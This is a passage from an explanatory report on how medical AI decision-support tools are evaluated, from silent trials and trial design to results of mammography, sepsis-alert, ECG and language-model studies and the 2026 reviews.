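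Sometimes a silent trial is most useful when the model fails. When the kidney model described earlier fell to an AUROC of 0.50, it was flagging every kidney as obstructed. Its developers suspected that the new patients' ages and the affected side had caused the drop, but adjusting for both raised the AUROC only to 0.51. *The silent trial* identifies the file format as the main cause. The training images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs recovered most of the loss. Even then, the model correctly cleared only about a third of the unobstructed kidneys, so it still needed work before any clinician saw a result.

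*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered 75 studies from 16 countries. It found that researchers differed widely in what they reported and paid relatively little attention to how people would use the tools. As far as Campanella and colleagues knew in 2026, EAGLE's silent trial was the only one to test a model that reads standard stained slides. There were no formal guidelines for silent trials in February 2026, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Project CANAIRI is drafting some, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

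### Small live evaluations

The next step is to let a few clinicians see the output and act on it. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (DECIDE-AI; Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out what researchers should report about this stage. It compares this stage to the early phases of drug testing, which check safety in small groups before a large trial measures benefit.

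Such a study might involve ten nurses on one ward for two months. The researchers would watch how the nurses use the tool, ask why they reject its advice and look for harm. They might find problems that a silent trial would miss, such as nurses dismissing every alert during the shift handover, or several of them reading a score of 60 as a 60% risk.

DECIDE-AI treats clinicians as study participants as well as patients, because a tool may help a novice but not an expert. A control group is optional, since small studies rarely have enough patients and clinicians to measure a difference in outcomes. Researchers may also change the software during the study if they do so safely and report it. In a large comparative trial, an unplanned change could make the results impossible to interpret.

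Clinicians' trust in a tool also changes as they gain experience with it, and this affects how much the tool influences their decisions. An early study can therefore help researchers decide when to start collecting data in a larger trial. If they start on the first day, they partly measure how staff behave while learning to use the tool.

*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* examined hospital alerts for deteriorating patients. Half of the groups that introduced an alert had first run a small trial, including every group that later reported lower hospital mortality. This link may exist only because careful teams both run small trials and look after patients well. Small trials are weak evidence of benefit, since patients may do well because they were healthier to begin with or because the nurses knew that researchers were watching.

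### Before-and-after comparisons

A hospital can study many more patients by switching the tool on for everyone and comparing outcomes before and after, as the San Diego hospitals did with COMPOSER. This design costs little, and a large, sudden improvement after years of stable results is reasonable evidence that something changed at the launch.

Staff, seasons, treatments and patients can all change after a tool is launched. Suppose deaths among patients with sepsis fall from 12% to 10% in the year after the launch, but also fall from 12% to 10.5% at a similar hospital without the tool. The tool could then account for only half a percentage point of the two-point fall. Researchers can strengthen a before-and-after study by adding such comparison hospitals and by plotting outcomes month by month to see whether the trend changed at the launch or was already under way. Neither method separates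 the tool's effect from the effects of anything else the hospital introduced at the same time, such as a training course on sepsis.

An alert can also change which patients the hospital counts as having sepsis. Suppose doctors recognise sepsis in 100 patients a year, of whom 20 die. After the alert is launched, they also diagnose 25 patients with milder sepsis, one of whom dies. Mortality falls from 20% to 16.8% (21 of 125), even though the alert has saved nobody. Counting deaths among all admitted patients would avoid this error, but most of those patients never had sepsis, so a real benefit would be harder to detect.

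### Stepped-wedge rollouts

A group of hospitals usually can't install a tool everywhere on the same day. A stepped-wedge trial makes use of this staggered rollout by randomizing the order in which the hospitals receive the tool.

| Hospital, in random order | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Without | With | With | With | With |
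| Second | Without | Without | With | With | With |
| Third | Without | Without | Without | With | With |
| Fourth | Without | Without | Without | Without | With |

From month 4 to month 12, some hospitals have the tool and others don't. A winter with many infections affects both groups, so researchers can allow for it. Because the hospitals get the tool in random order, managers can't start with their best-run hospital. Every hospital gets the tool in the end, which makes it easier to win staff support for the trial.

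The weakness is that most of the data with the tool come from later months than the data without it. Researchers need a statistical model to separate the tool's effect from other changes over time, and the result depends on the model's assumptions. If one hospital was already improving faster than the others, or if staff get better at using the tool over the year, a simple model may give the wrong result. The group also plans to install the tool everywhere before it knows whether the tool works.

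### Randomising hospitals, clinicians or patients

A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole hospitals, wards or clinicians to work with or without the tool. Both groups are studied over the same months and keep their assignment until the trial ends.

The main reason to randomise groups is contamination, which happens when a clinician who has used the tool applies what they learned from it to patients in the control group. For example, a doctor might receive sepsis alerts for a random half of her patients. If she notices that alerts often follow a rise in breathing rate, she may start checking her other patients' breathing rates more carefully. Their care then improves too, and the trial underestimates the tool's effect.

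The error can also make the tool look better than it is. A doctor who has come to rely on alerts may be reassured when a control patient has none, although the software is hiding them. She might then give that patient worse care than she would have before the tool arrived.

The Nairobi trial of AI Consult randomised clinicians for this reason, but colleagues in the same clinic can still talk to each other. Randomising whole clinics would reduce this problem, but with only six clinics, chance could easily put the three best ones in the same group. Staff also know which group they are in, and this may affect which patients they enrol unless the researchers include every eligible patient automatically.

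In an individually randomised trial, chance decides separately for each patient whether the tool is used. With thousands of patients, the two groups will be very similar in age, illness and everything else, including things nobody measured. This design works well if clinicians learn few general lessons from the tool. It makes sense in breast screening, because a radiologist learns little about one woman's mammogram from a mark the tool made on another's. It is riskier for an alert that could change a doctor's habits, since the change could also affect patients treated without the tool.

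Even a well-run trial of this kind compares only one version of a tool with usual care at particular hospitals, and it may not show why the tool worked. A sepsis alert could save lives merely because it prompts nurses to check on patients more often, in which case alerts at random times might help just as much.

Readers also need to check what the researchers randomised. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed the same 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Accuracy was 91.7% with AI and 83.2% without. The result is useful, but it comes from a reader study rather than a trial of patient care.

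### How many patients a study needs

Measuring accuracy takes far fewer patients than measuring outcomes. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a study needs:

1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 384 sick patients

If 2% of patients have the condition, researchers must follow about 19,200 people to find 384 cases. A large hospital could do this within months by running the tool without showing its output to clinicians.

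Now consider an alert that lowers mortality from 10% to 9%. It saves one life per 100 patients, which most hospitals would be delighted with, but the difference is hard to tell from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 13,500 patients

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the effect makes the trial about four times as large.

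Randomising clusters increases the number of patients a trial needs. Patients at one hospital share doctors and routines, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and each extra patient there adds less information. Researchers therefore multiply the number they would need if they randomised patients individually by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the cluster size and *r* is the intracluster correlation, a measure of how alike the outcomes are. For clusters of 500 and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about six.

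| Design and true effect | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| Individual randomisation, mortality falls from 10% to 8% | 3,200 |
| Individual randomisation, mortality falls from 10% to 9% | 13,500 |
| The same, but contamination gives control patients half the benefit | 53,000 |
| Clusters of 500, mortality falls from 10% to 9% | 81,000 |

The trial in the last row requires 162 clusters in each group. Enrolling more patients at each hospital would hardly help, since even with unlimited patients it would need about 135 per group.

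On these figures, individual randomisation takes fewer patients unless contamination removes more than about 60% of the effect. But a contaminated trial still underestimates the benefit, however many patients it enrols. The choice depends on whether the researchers mainly want to know if the tool helps or how much.

Researchers can run a smaller trial by measuring something that changes more than the death rate, such as the time until a patient receives antibiotics. This is a sensible early measure, but faster treatment does not guarantee fewer deaths.

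### How few tools get this far

In *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties*, Ghimire, Chari and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,063 studies and recorded what stage each study's model had reached.

| Furthest stage reached | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Built a model | 679 | 63.9% |
| Tested it on data from another place or period | 332 | 31.2% |
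| Released something usable, such as a web application | 34 | 3.2% |
| Evaluated it prospectively in the clinic | 15 | 1.4% |
| Measured its impact on care | 0 | 0% |
| Reported regulatory clearance or routine use | 3 | 0.3% |

Only 52 of the reviewed studies (4.9%) went beyond testing on existing data to produce a usable tool or run a prospective evaluation. None measured impact, although three reported clearance or routine use. The review counted studies rather than tools, so one model could appear several times, and its search may have missed trials not described as prediction research.

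Poor discrimination does not seem to be holding these models back. Their average AUROC was 0.86, and it was the same when only externally validated models were included. But only 36% of the studies reported calibration, and about nine in ten had a high risk of bias. Ghimire and colleagues conclude that the field now needs local calibration, usable interfaces, silent testing and studies that can detect changes in decisions and outcomes.

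### What researchers have to report

Several checklists make such studies easier to judge. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers studies that build or test a prediction model. It lists details to report, such as where the data came from, how the researchers defined the outcome and how they handled missing values. For trials, researchers can use SPIRIT-AI when writing the protocol and CONSORT-AI when reporting the results.

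Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, list the 14 items that CONSORT-AI adds to the general rules for reporting trials. Researchers should name the version of the software, because without it a hospital can't tell whether the product on offer is the one in the trial. They should also explain any change during the trial and describe what happened when input data were poor or missing, what skills users needed and how the output contributed to decisions. They must report any analysis of the tool's errors or justify not having done one. Journal editors told the group that submitted papers often lacked details about the AI and how clinicians used it.

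A study can be completely reported and still be unsound. For example, a before-and-after comparison can satisfy every item on a reporting checklist without separating the tool's effect from seasonal changes.

### Is it reasonable to demand trials?

One objection is that software changes faster than trials finish, so a trial may prove the value of a version that is no longer sold. In the review of deterioration alerts, silent tests lasted 4.4 months on average and small trials 10.1 months, which adds up to more than a year before a large trial begins. Epic released a new sepsis model four years after the first, and developers of language models replace theirs much sooner.

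A trial's result may not hold after the tool is updated, but a trial tests more than the algorithm. A good trial of a sepsis alert also tests whether warning nurses earlier changes treatment and survival. If the next version keeps the same alert and is at least as accurate in a silent trial, much of the earlier result probably still applies. It is less likely to apply if the update changes what clinicians see or how often alerts appear.

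Trials can also be faster. A pragmatic trial tests the tool in ordinary care, on the patients it would normally be used for. A registry-based trial takes outcomes from an existing database, such as a cancer registry, which saves most of the cost of following patients. A hospital can also build randomisation into its record system. When a patient qualifies, the system randomly shows or withholds the alert, and later collects the outcome from the same record. A network with 60,000 eligible patients a year would reach the 27,000 it needs in under six months. It could then leave the randomisation running and compare each new version of the tool with the last. If contamination is likely, the system can randomise wards instead, although that takes more patients.

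A second objection, that many tools are too harmless to justify the cost, is right for some of them. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* argues that a measurement aid whose output a pathologist reviews needs less evidence than an autonomous system that rules out a molecular test. For the measurement aid, external validation and a short silent trial might be enough. EAGLE would need more if laboratories relied on it to skip rapid tests. The evidence required should also depend on the number of patients, because a tool that causes one needless biopsy per 1,000 people will cause 1,000 in a population of a million.

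For tools in between, researchers can get more out of observational data. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends target trial emulation, in which researchers write the protocol for an imaginary randomised trial and then follow it as closely as existing records allow. The protocol has to specify who is eligible, what clinicians do after an alert and when follow-up starts. The start of follow-up is easy to get wrong. If patients count as "treated after an alert" only once they receive treatment, anyone who dies while waiting is counted as untreated, and the alert looks better than it is. *AI as an intervention* suggests using silent trials and careful analysis of past decisions to choose which tools deserve an expensive trial. These methods are useful for making that choice, but unlike randomisation, they cannot rule out unmeasured differences between patients.

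The most serious objection to a trial is that it withholds a tool from people it would help. If an alert lowers mortality from 10% to 9%, about 135 of the 13,500 control patients will die because they didn't have it. But researchers run the trial because they don't know whether the alert helps. If it instead raises mortality by one percentage point, switching it on everywhere would cause one extra death per 100 patients for as long as it stays on, and a hospital might never notice.

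Researchers can also reduce the number of patients who go without the tool. If nine in ten receive it, the trial needs about 75,000 patients instead of 27,000, but only 7,500 of them are controls. Researchers can plan interim checks and stop the trial early if the benefit or harm is clear. If a hospital group can't install the tool everywhere at once, some patients will have to wait for it anyway, so the group can choose at random which hospitals get it first.

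## What have prospective trials of these tools found?

The largest trials come from breast screening, where radiologists had adopted an earlier generation of software because it did well on test images. Large comparisons showed years later that it wasn't helping in ordinary clinics.

### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist looks at them again. The FDA approved it in 1998 after promising studies on stored images. Medicare raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients.

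Results in ordinary practice were much worse. Of 43 facilities in three US states, seven installed CAD between 1998 and 2002. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and their biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The number of cancers they found hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women they screened with CAD had cancer, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The software put up to four marks on the average mammogram, and radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer.

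A later comparison covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 87.3% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 exams either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it, although the 95% confidence interval for that ratio (0.29 to 0.97) fell just short of 1, which would mean no effect. CAD cost more than $400 million a year in the United States at the time.

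Neither comparison was randomised, and the clinics that bought CAD may have differed from the others. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a better result for CAD in a randomised trial of 31,057 women in England. For 28 of every 30 women, the mammogram was judged both by two readers and, separately, by a single reader with CAD. The two readers caught 199 of 227 cancers and the single reader with CAD caught 198. The single reader with CAD recalled slightly more women for further tests (3.9%, compared with 3.4% for two readers).

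The English and American results are hard to reconcile. Two readers usually catch more cancers than one, and in England CAD seems to have helped about as much as a second reader, but in the United States it seems not to have helped at all. One possible reason is that American radiologists were already recalling about 9% of women, which left fewer missed cancers for the software to find. Readers may also pay more attention to the software's marks in a trial than in routine practice.

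### MASAI: AI in Swedish breast screening

Newer programs use neural networks and are much more accurate on stored images. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara correctly classifies most cancers that screening finds and about half of interval cancers. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening exam, either before the next exam or within two years of the last scheduled one. Some were visible on the earlier images, and others grew afterwards.

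*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, the Swedish trial of Transpara. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers.

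In the AI group, one radiologist read each exam that the software scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read each high-risk exam, with the software's marks to guide them. A radiologist therefore read every mammogram, but most women's exams had one reader instead of two. If the most suspicious tenth of exams went to two radiologists, 1,000 women would need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a cut of 45%. This is close to the 44% reduction reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

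The new arrangement saves so much work that it would be worth having even if it caught no more cancers, provided it didn't miss many more. The researchers therefore ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin in MASAI was 20%, so to pass, the trial had to show with reasonable confidence that the interval cancer rate with AI was less than 1.20 times the standard rate.

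The interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. If 100,000 women had 176 interval cancers under standard reading, the results are compatible with 114 to 208 with AI. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial (82 interval cancers compared with 93), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 would take nearly 590,000 women in each group, according to the sample-size formula in the previous section.

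Sensitivity, a secondary outcome, showed the statistically stronger result, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial defined sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, and the number of cancers found at screening can be calculated from the published sensitivities.

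| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All known cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screening rounds. Two randomised groups of this size should contain about the same number of women with cancer, so the standard group probably has undetected counterparts to most of the AI group's 65 extra cancers (76 minus 11). Some of these will turn up at a later screening round, when they may be harder to treat. Others might never cause illness, and finding these (overdiagnosis) exposes women to treatment they don't need.

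In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes the optimistic view of the additional cancers because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The pattern looks better than CAD's. In the larger American comparison, CAD was associated with more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, but not with more invasive cancer. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was for invasive cancer. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), although Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively. Still, some small invasive tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. If AI is finding cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the standard group at later screening rounds, but if it is overdiagnosing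 them, the AI group's initial excess should remain.

False alarms did not increase noticeably. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that, at an interim safety check on the first 80,033 women, radiologists had recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the standard group, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both.

MASAI confirmed much of what the retrospective studies had suggested, but interval cancers fell by only 12%, far less than might be expected from software that recognises about half of them on stored images. A mark prevents an interval cancer only if the radiologist believes it and recalls the woman. Under the new reading schedule, radiologists also missed some cancers that a second reader would have caught. These effects can't be separated in this trial because the AI group received the marks and the new schedule together.

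Google's mammography system has so far been tested on live cases only in a silent run, in which its results did not affect care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first describes a test on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services, in which the system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. These figures are lower than MASAI's partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so counted more later cancers. They then ran the system silently on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, but the data had shifted and they had to recalibrate the threshold.

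### Sepsis and deterioration alerts

No trial of a hospital alert has been as large as MASAI. Taj and colleagues searched for studies in which AI advised clinicians during live care in internal medicine, and found nine. Four reported lower mortality, but three of those were not randomised. The table shows these three and a randomised trial of a sepsis alert.

| Alert | Randomised? | Patients | Comparison | Main result |
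|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) | No | 43,949 hospital stays with an alert, 19 hospitals | Hospitals that had not installed it yet | 30-day mortality 16% lower in relative terms |
| TREWS (Adams and colleagues, 2022) | No | 6,877 patients with sepsis, 5 hospitals | Patients whose alert no clinician confirmed within three hours | Mortality 3.3 percentage points lower |
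| COMPOSER (Boussina and colleagues, 2024) | No | 6,217 patients with sepsis, 2 emergency departments | Forecast from the period before launch | Mortality 1.9 percentage points lower |
| Sepsis flag with a message to the pharmacist (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022) | Yes | 598 patients with sepsis, 1 emergency department | Standard care | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 |

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, monitored 590,736 patients and prompted a clinician to confirm each suspected case of sepsis. The mortality analysis compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed promptly with patients whose alert a clinician ignored, rejected or responded to late. Everyone in the analysis had an alert, so it doesn't show how mortality differed between patients with and without one.

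Such a comparison can make a useless alert look effective. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis arrive on quiet shifts, where 10% die, and 1,000 on busy shifts, where 14% die because care is slower. Doctors confirm 80% of alerts on quiet shifts and 40% on busy ones, and the alert has no effect. Among the 1,200 patients with a confirmed alert, 136 die, or 11.3%. Among the other 800, 104 die, or 13.0%. The alert appears to cut mortality by 1.7 percentage points. Adams and colleagues sensibly adjusted for how sick the patients were, but this would not remove a difference caused by how busy the staff were.

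The COMPOSER study avoids that problem by counting patients whether or not anyone responded to the alert. Boussina and colleagues used data from before December 2022 to forecast mortality without the alert, then compared the forecast with actual mortality up to April 2023. Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). Over the same period, the share of patients who received the full bundle, a set of tests and treatments that guidelines recommend for sepsis, rose by 5.0 percentage points.

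The increase in full bundles is unlikely to explain the whole fall in mortality. If it did, five extra bundles per 100 patients would have prevented 1.9 deaths, or more than one death for every three bundles, when only about 11% of these patients were dying in the first place. The alert may have helped in other ways, such as getting antibiotics to patients sooner even when the rest of the bundle was incomplete. The true fall in mortality could also be much smaller than 1.9 points, or part of it could have another cause. Either would be hard to detect in a five-month period after launch.

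The Advance Alert Monitor study has the best design of the non-randomised studies in the table. It resembled a stepped-wedge trial, except that nobody randomised the order in which hospitals adopted the tool, so better-prepared hospitals may have gone first. A team of nurses also reviewed the scores remotely, and some of the benefit may have come from them.

Tarabichi and colleagues' trial is the strongest evidence that a sepsis alert changes care, because it randomised which patients' alerts reached staff. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics about 40 minutes earlier and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5). But with 598 patients at one centre, the trial was far too small to measure an effect on mortality. The message to the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the model. Taj and colleagues conclude from all nine studies that benefit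 seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and how they respond as on how well the model ranks patients.

Only one of the six randomised trials in their review had mortality as its primary endpoint, and the effect in that trial was concentrated in patients the algorithm had classed as high-risk. Most results favour sepsis alerts, and the better alerts are probably saving some lives, but nobody has yet shown this in a large randomised trial.

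### An alert from heart tracings

Randomised evidence is better for a program that checks ordinary electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart. In a trial that Yao and colleagues published in 2021, also included in Taj and colleagues' review, some care teams at 45 US primary care sites received the program's results and others did not. The trial included 22,641 adults with no earlier diagnosis of heart failure. Doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat, in 2.1% of patients whose care teams received the results and 1.6% of the other patients.

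This is five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Among patients whose tracing the program flagged, 19.5% were diagnosed when their doctors had the warning and 14.5% when they did not. Roughly four in five flagged patients therefore went undiagnosed even with the warning. Some were false alarms, and others may never have had the ultrasound scan needed to confirm or rule out the condition. The trial showed that the program helps doctors find weak hearts. Patients probably benefit, because treatment for the condition is effective, but the trial did not measure whether they did.

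### Language models in live care

The largest live study of a language model advising clinicians comes from Penda Health in Nairobi, whose tool AI Consult comments on the clinician's notes during the visit. Penda gave the tool to about half of 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who describe this as a quality improvement study, compared the two groups across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians then rated the visit notes for errors.

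| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The tool reduced treatment errors by 13%, avoiding one in about 14 visits, which implies that the physicians found a treatment error in roughly half of the visits conducted without it. At that rate, even a modest relative improvement affects many patients. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda.

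Patients' own reports improved less clearly. In routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both figures are very low given how common errors were. Most people who visit a primary care clinic have something that gets better by itself, so a wrong prescription often makes no difference to how they feel a week later. The harm from an unnecessary antibiotic or an overlooked case of high blood pressure may take years to appear. To confirm a fall from 4.3% to 3.8%, a study would need about 24,000 patients in each group, and more to account for patients who share a clinician.

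Judging care from notes is also a problem because AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details. Some of the 32% fall in history-taking errors could therefore reflect fuller notes about the same conversation. This is less of a concern for prescriptions, which clinicians have to write down anyway. Korom and colleagues also had language models grade the visits. GPT-4.1's grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades. The model may have been more thorough, but it may also be biased towards care that follows a similar model's advice, so the physicians' figure seems safer to use.

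The researchers come mainly from Penda and from OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. They report the weak result for patients in the introduction but not in the abstract. They found no case in their safety reports in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, and they found that the tool's effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. Over the study, the share of visits in which the AI group's notes initially drew a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that the clinicians were learning from the tool.

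Agweyu and colleagues' later trial of AI Consult was randomised, so it gives a fairer comparison of treatment decisions. But it was far too small to detect a realistic difference in treatment failures.

When 50 physicians worked through written cases in an experiment, GPT-4 made little difference to their scores. Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, report median scores of 76% with the model and 74% with the usual resources. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with their usual resources, so testing only the model would have been very misleading about how much it would help a doctor.

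### A tool that doctors stopped opening

An emergency department study had a more basic problem. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. For four weeks, doctors in one unit of a large hospital could consult SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, while a parallel unit worked as usual. The study included 1,138 patients and followed the DECIDE-AI approach to small early evaluations. Yesil does not describe any randomisation.

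Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs to be clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. It also fell within each shift, as every additional hour at work reduced by 28% the odds that a doctor would open the system. A doctor who opened it for half of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about one in five after four hours and one in 15 after eight.

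Yesil attributes both declines to fatigue, but the fall over four weeks needs a further explanation, since doctors were presumably no more tired at the end of a shift in the fourth week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients the system was useful for. The odds that they used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Late in a shift, doctors may also have fewer new decisions to make because they are finishing with patients they have already assessed.

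Low use makes a tool's benefit harder to detect. If SHAKED saved 20 minutes each time a doctor opened it, and doctors opened it for half of the patients, the average saving would be 10 minutes per patient, about the size of the difference in this study. So the result does not show that the advice was worthless, although the hospital would still save only 10 minutes per patient at that rate of use.

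### What the reviews of 2026 found

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) collected 54 randomised trials of medical AI and classed 40 (74.1%) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative.

The 74% figure doesn't reliably show how well decision support works, because it combines different kinds of tools. The largest group, with 22 trials, tested conversational and adaptive tools, such as chatbots that coach people to manage diabetes or stop smoking, and had the most consistently positive results. Another 17 trials tested software that detects patterns in images or signals, which usually improved diagnostic accuracy. The 15 trials of tools that predict events or recommend treatment had mixed results, which depended on how well the tool fitted into clinicians' work.

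The method of counting matters too. Each trial counts once, whether it had 20 participants or 288,832 clinical interactions. Twelve of the 54 trials compared AI with no intervention or a waiting list, which is easier to beat than good ordinary care. Ceccarelli and colleagues also considered the trial researchers' interpretation when deciding whether a result was positive.

Publication bias could raise the figure further. Suppose researchers finish 100 trials, half of them positive, and publish 45 of the positive trials but only 16 of the others. A reviewer would then find 61 trials, 74% of them positive. Nobody knows whether anything like this has happened with medical AI. The usual statistical checks need a group of comparable trials, and these trials differ too much in the tools they test and the outcomes they measure.

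Two reviews from October 2026 cover primary care, and neither found good evidence that patients benefit. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviewed ten studies of AI tools in use, six of them randomised. The results for finding disease were inconsistent. The electrocardiogram program worked, but a program that searched medical records for signs of dementia did not raise the number of new diagnoses (10.3% of patients, compared with 12.4% under usual care). Combining it with a patient questionnaire raised diagnoses to 15.4%. A program to identify people who might benefit from medication to prevent HIV had no overall effect. Only two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients. Neither found a benefit, and in the one on muscle and joint pain, patients under usual care scored better on a measure of physical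 function.

*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) covered 11 studies, four of them experiments. Effects were most consistent for structured tasks such as screening and referral. Only two studies included safety as a planned outcome, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the tool or overruled it. All the evidence came from high-income countries, because the review's search ended before the Penda study appeared.

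These reviews overlap, so they do not independently confirm each other. Both include Yao and colleagues' trial, as does Taj and colleagues' review, and the two primary care reviews share three randomised trials. They also disagree about quality. Jain and colleagues rated all their randomised trials as raising "some concerns", while Naye and colleagues rated all of theirs, including the three shared ones, as having a high risk of bias. There is so little evidence that these ratings affect how much of it remains usable.

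There are also few live studies in emergency departments. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that eight of 20 studies had evaluated a tool prospectively or in live care. Some tools were less accurate at new sites than on past records, but deaths among high-risk patients fell.

### Substitute outcomes and short studies

Most of the successes in these trials are on surrogate endpoints, which are measures that stand in for the outcome patients care about. Examples are time to antibiotics for surviving sepsis, and a new diagnosis of a weak heart for avoiding heart failure. In MASAI, the rate of interval cancers is a better surrogate than the number of cancers found at screening, because overdiagnosis raises the number found without reducing interval cancers.

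A weak surrogate measure can improve while care gets no better, or even worse. Ba Srada and colleagues describe an experiment in which 121 clinicians assessed simulated telehealth patients for strep throat. An AI program improved the clinicians' predictions, which would have looked like a clear success if the experiment had measured only accuracy. But they requested confirmatory tests at rates of 0.45 to 0.51 with the program, compared with 0.30 with a familiar scoring system. The program's advice was always right in this experiment, so the additional tests were largely unnecessary.

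Trials with short follow-up can miss a tool's effects or overestimate how much clinicians use it. The primary care studies that Naye and colleagues reviewed lasted one to 12 months, too short to detect most effects on chronic disease. MASAI followed women for two years, long enough to count interval cancers but not to find out whether fewer women die of breast cancer. Clinicians' use of a tool also changes over time. An early evaluation at Penda would have underestimated AI Consult's effect, which grew as clinicians took it up. In the emergency department, a study that stopped after the first few days would have overestimated use of SHAKED, because doctors used it for about two-thirds of their patients at first but less often later.

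## Do physicians catch the tool's mistakes?

Physicians catch some of a tool's mistakes, but in most experiments wrong advice leads them into errors they would not have made alone. They also reject some good advice. The result therefore depends on what physicians do when they disagree with the tool, and testing the physician or the tool alone cannot measure that.

### Why the two accuracies are not enough

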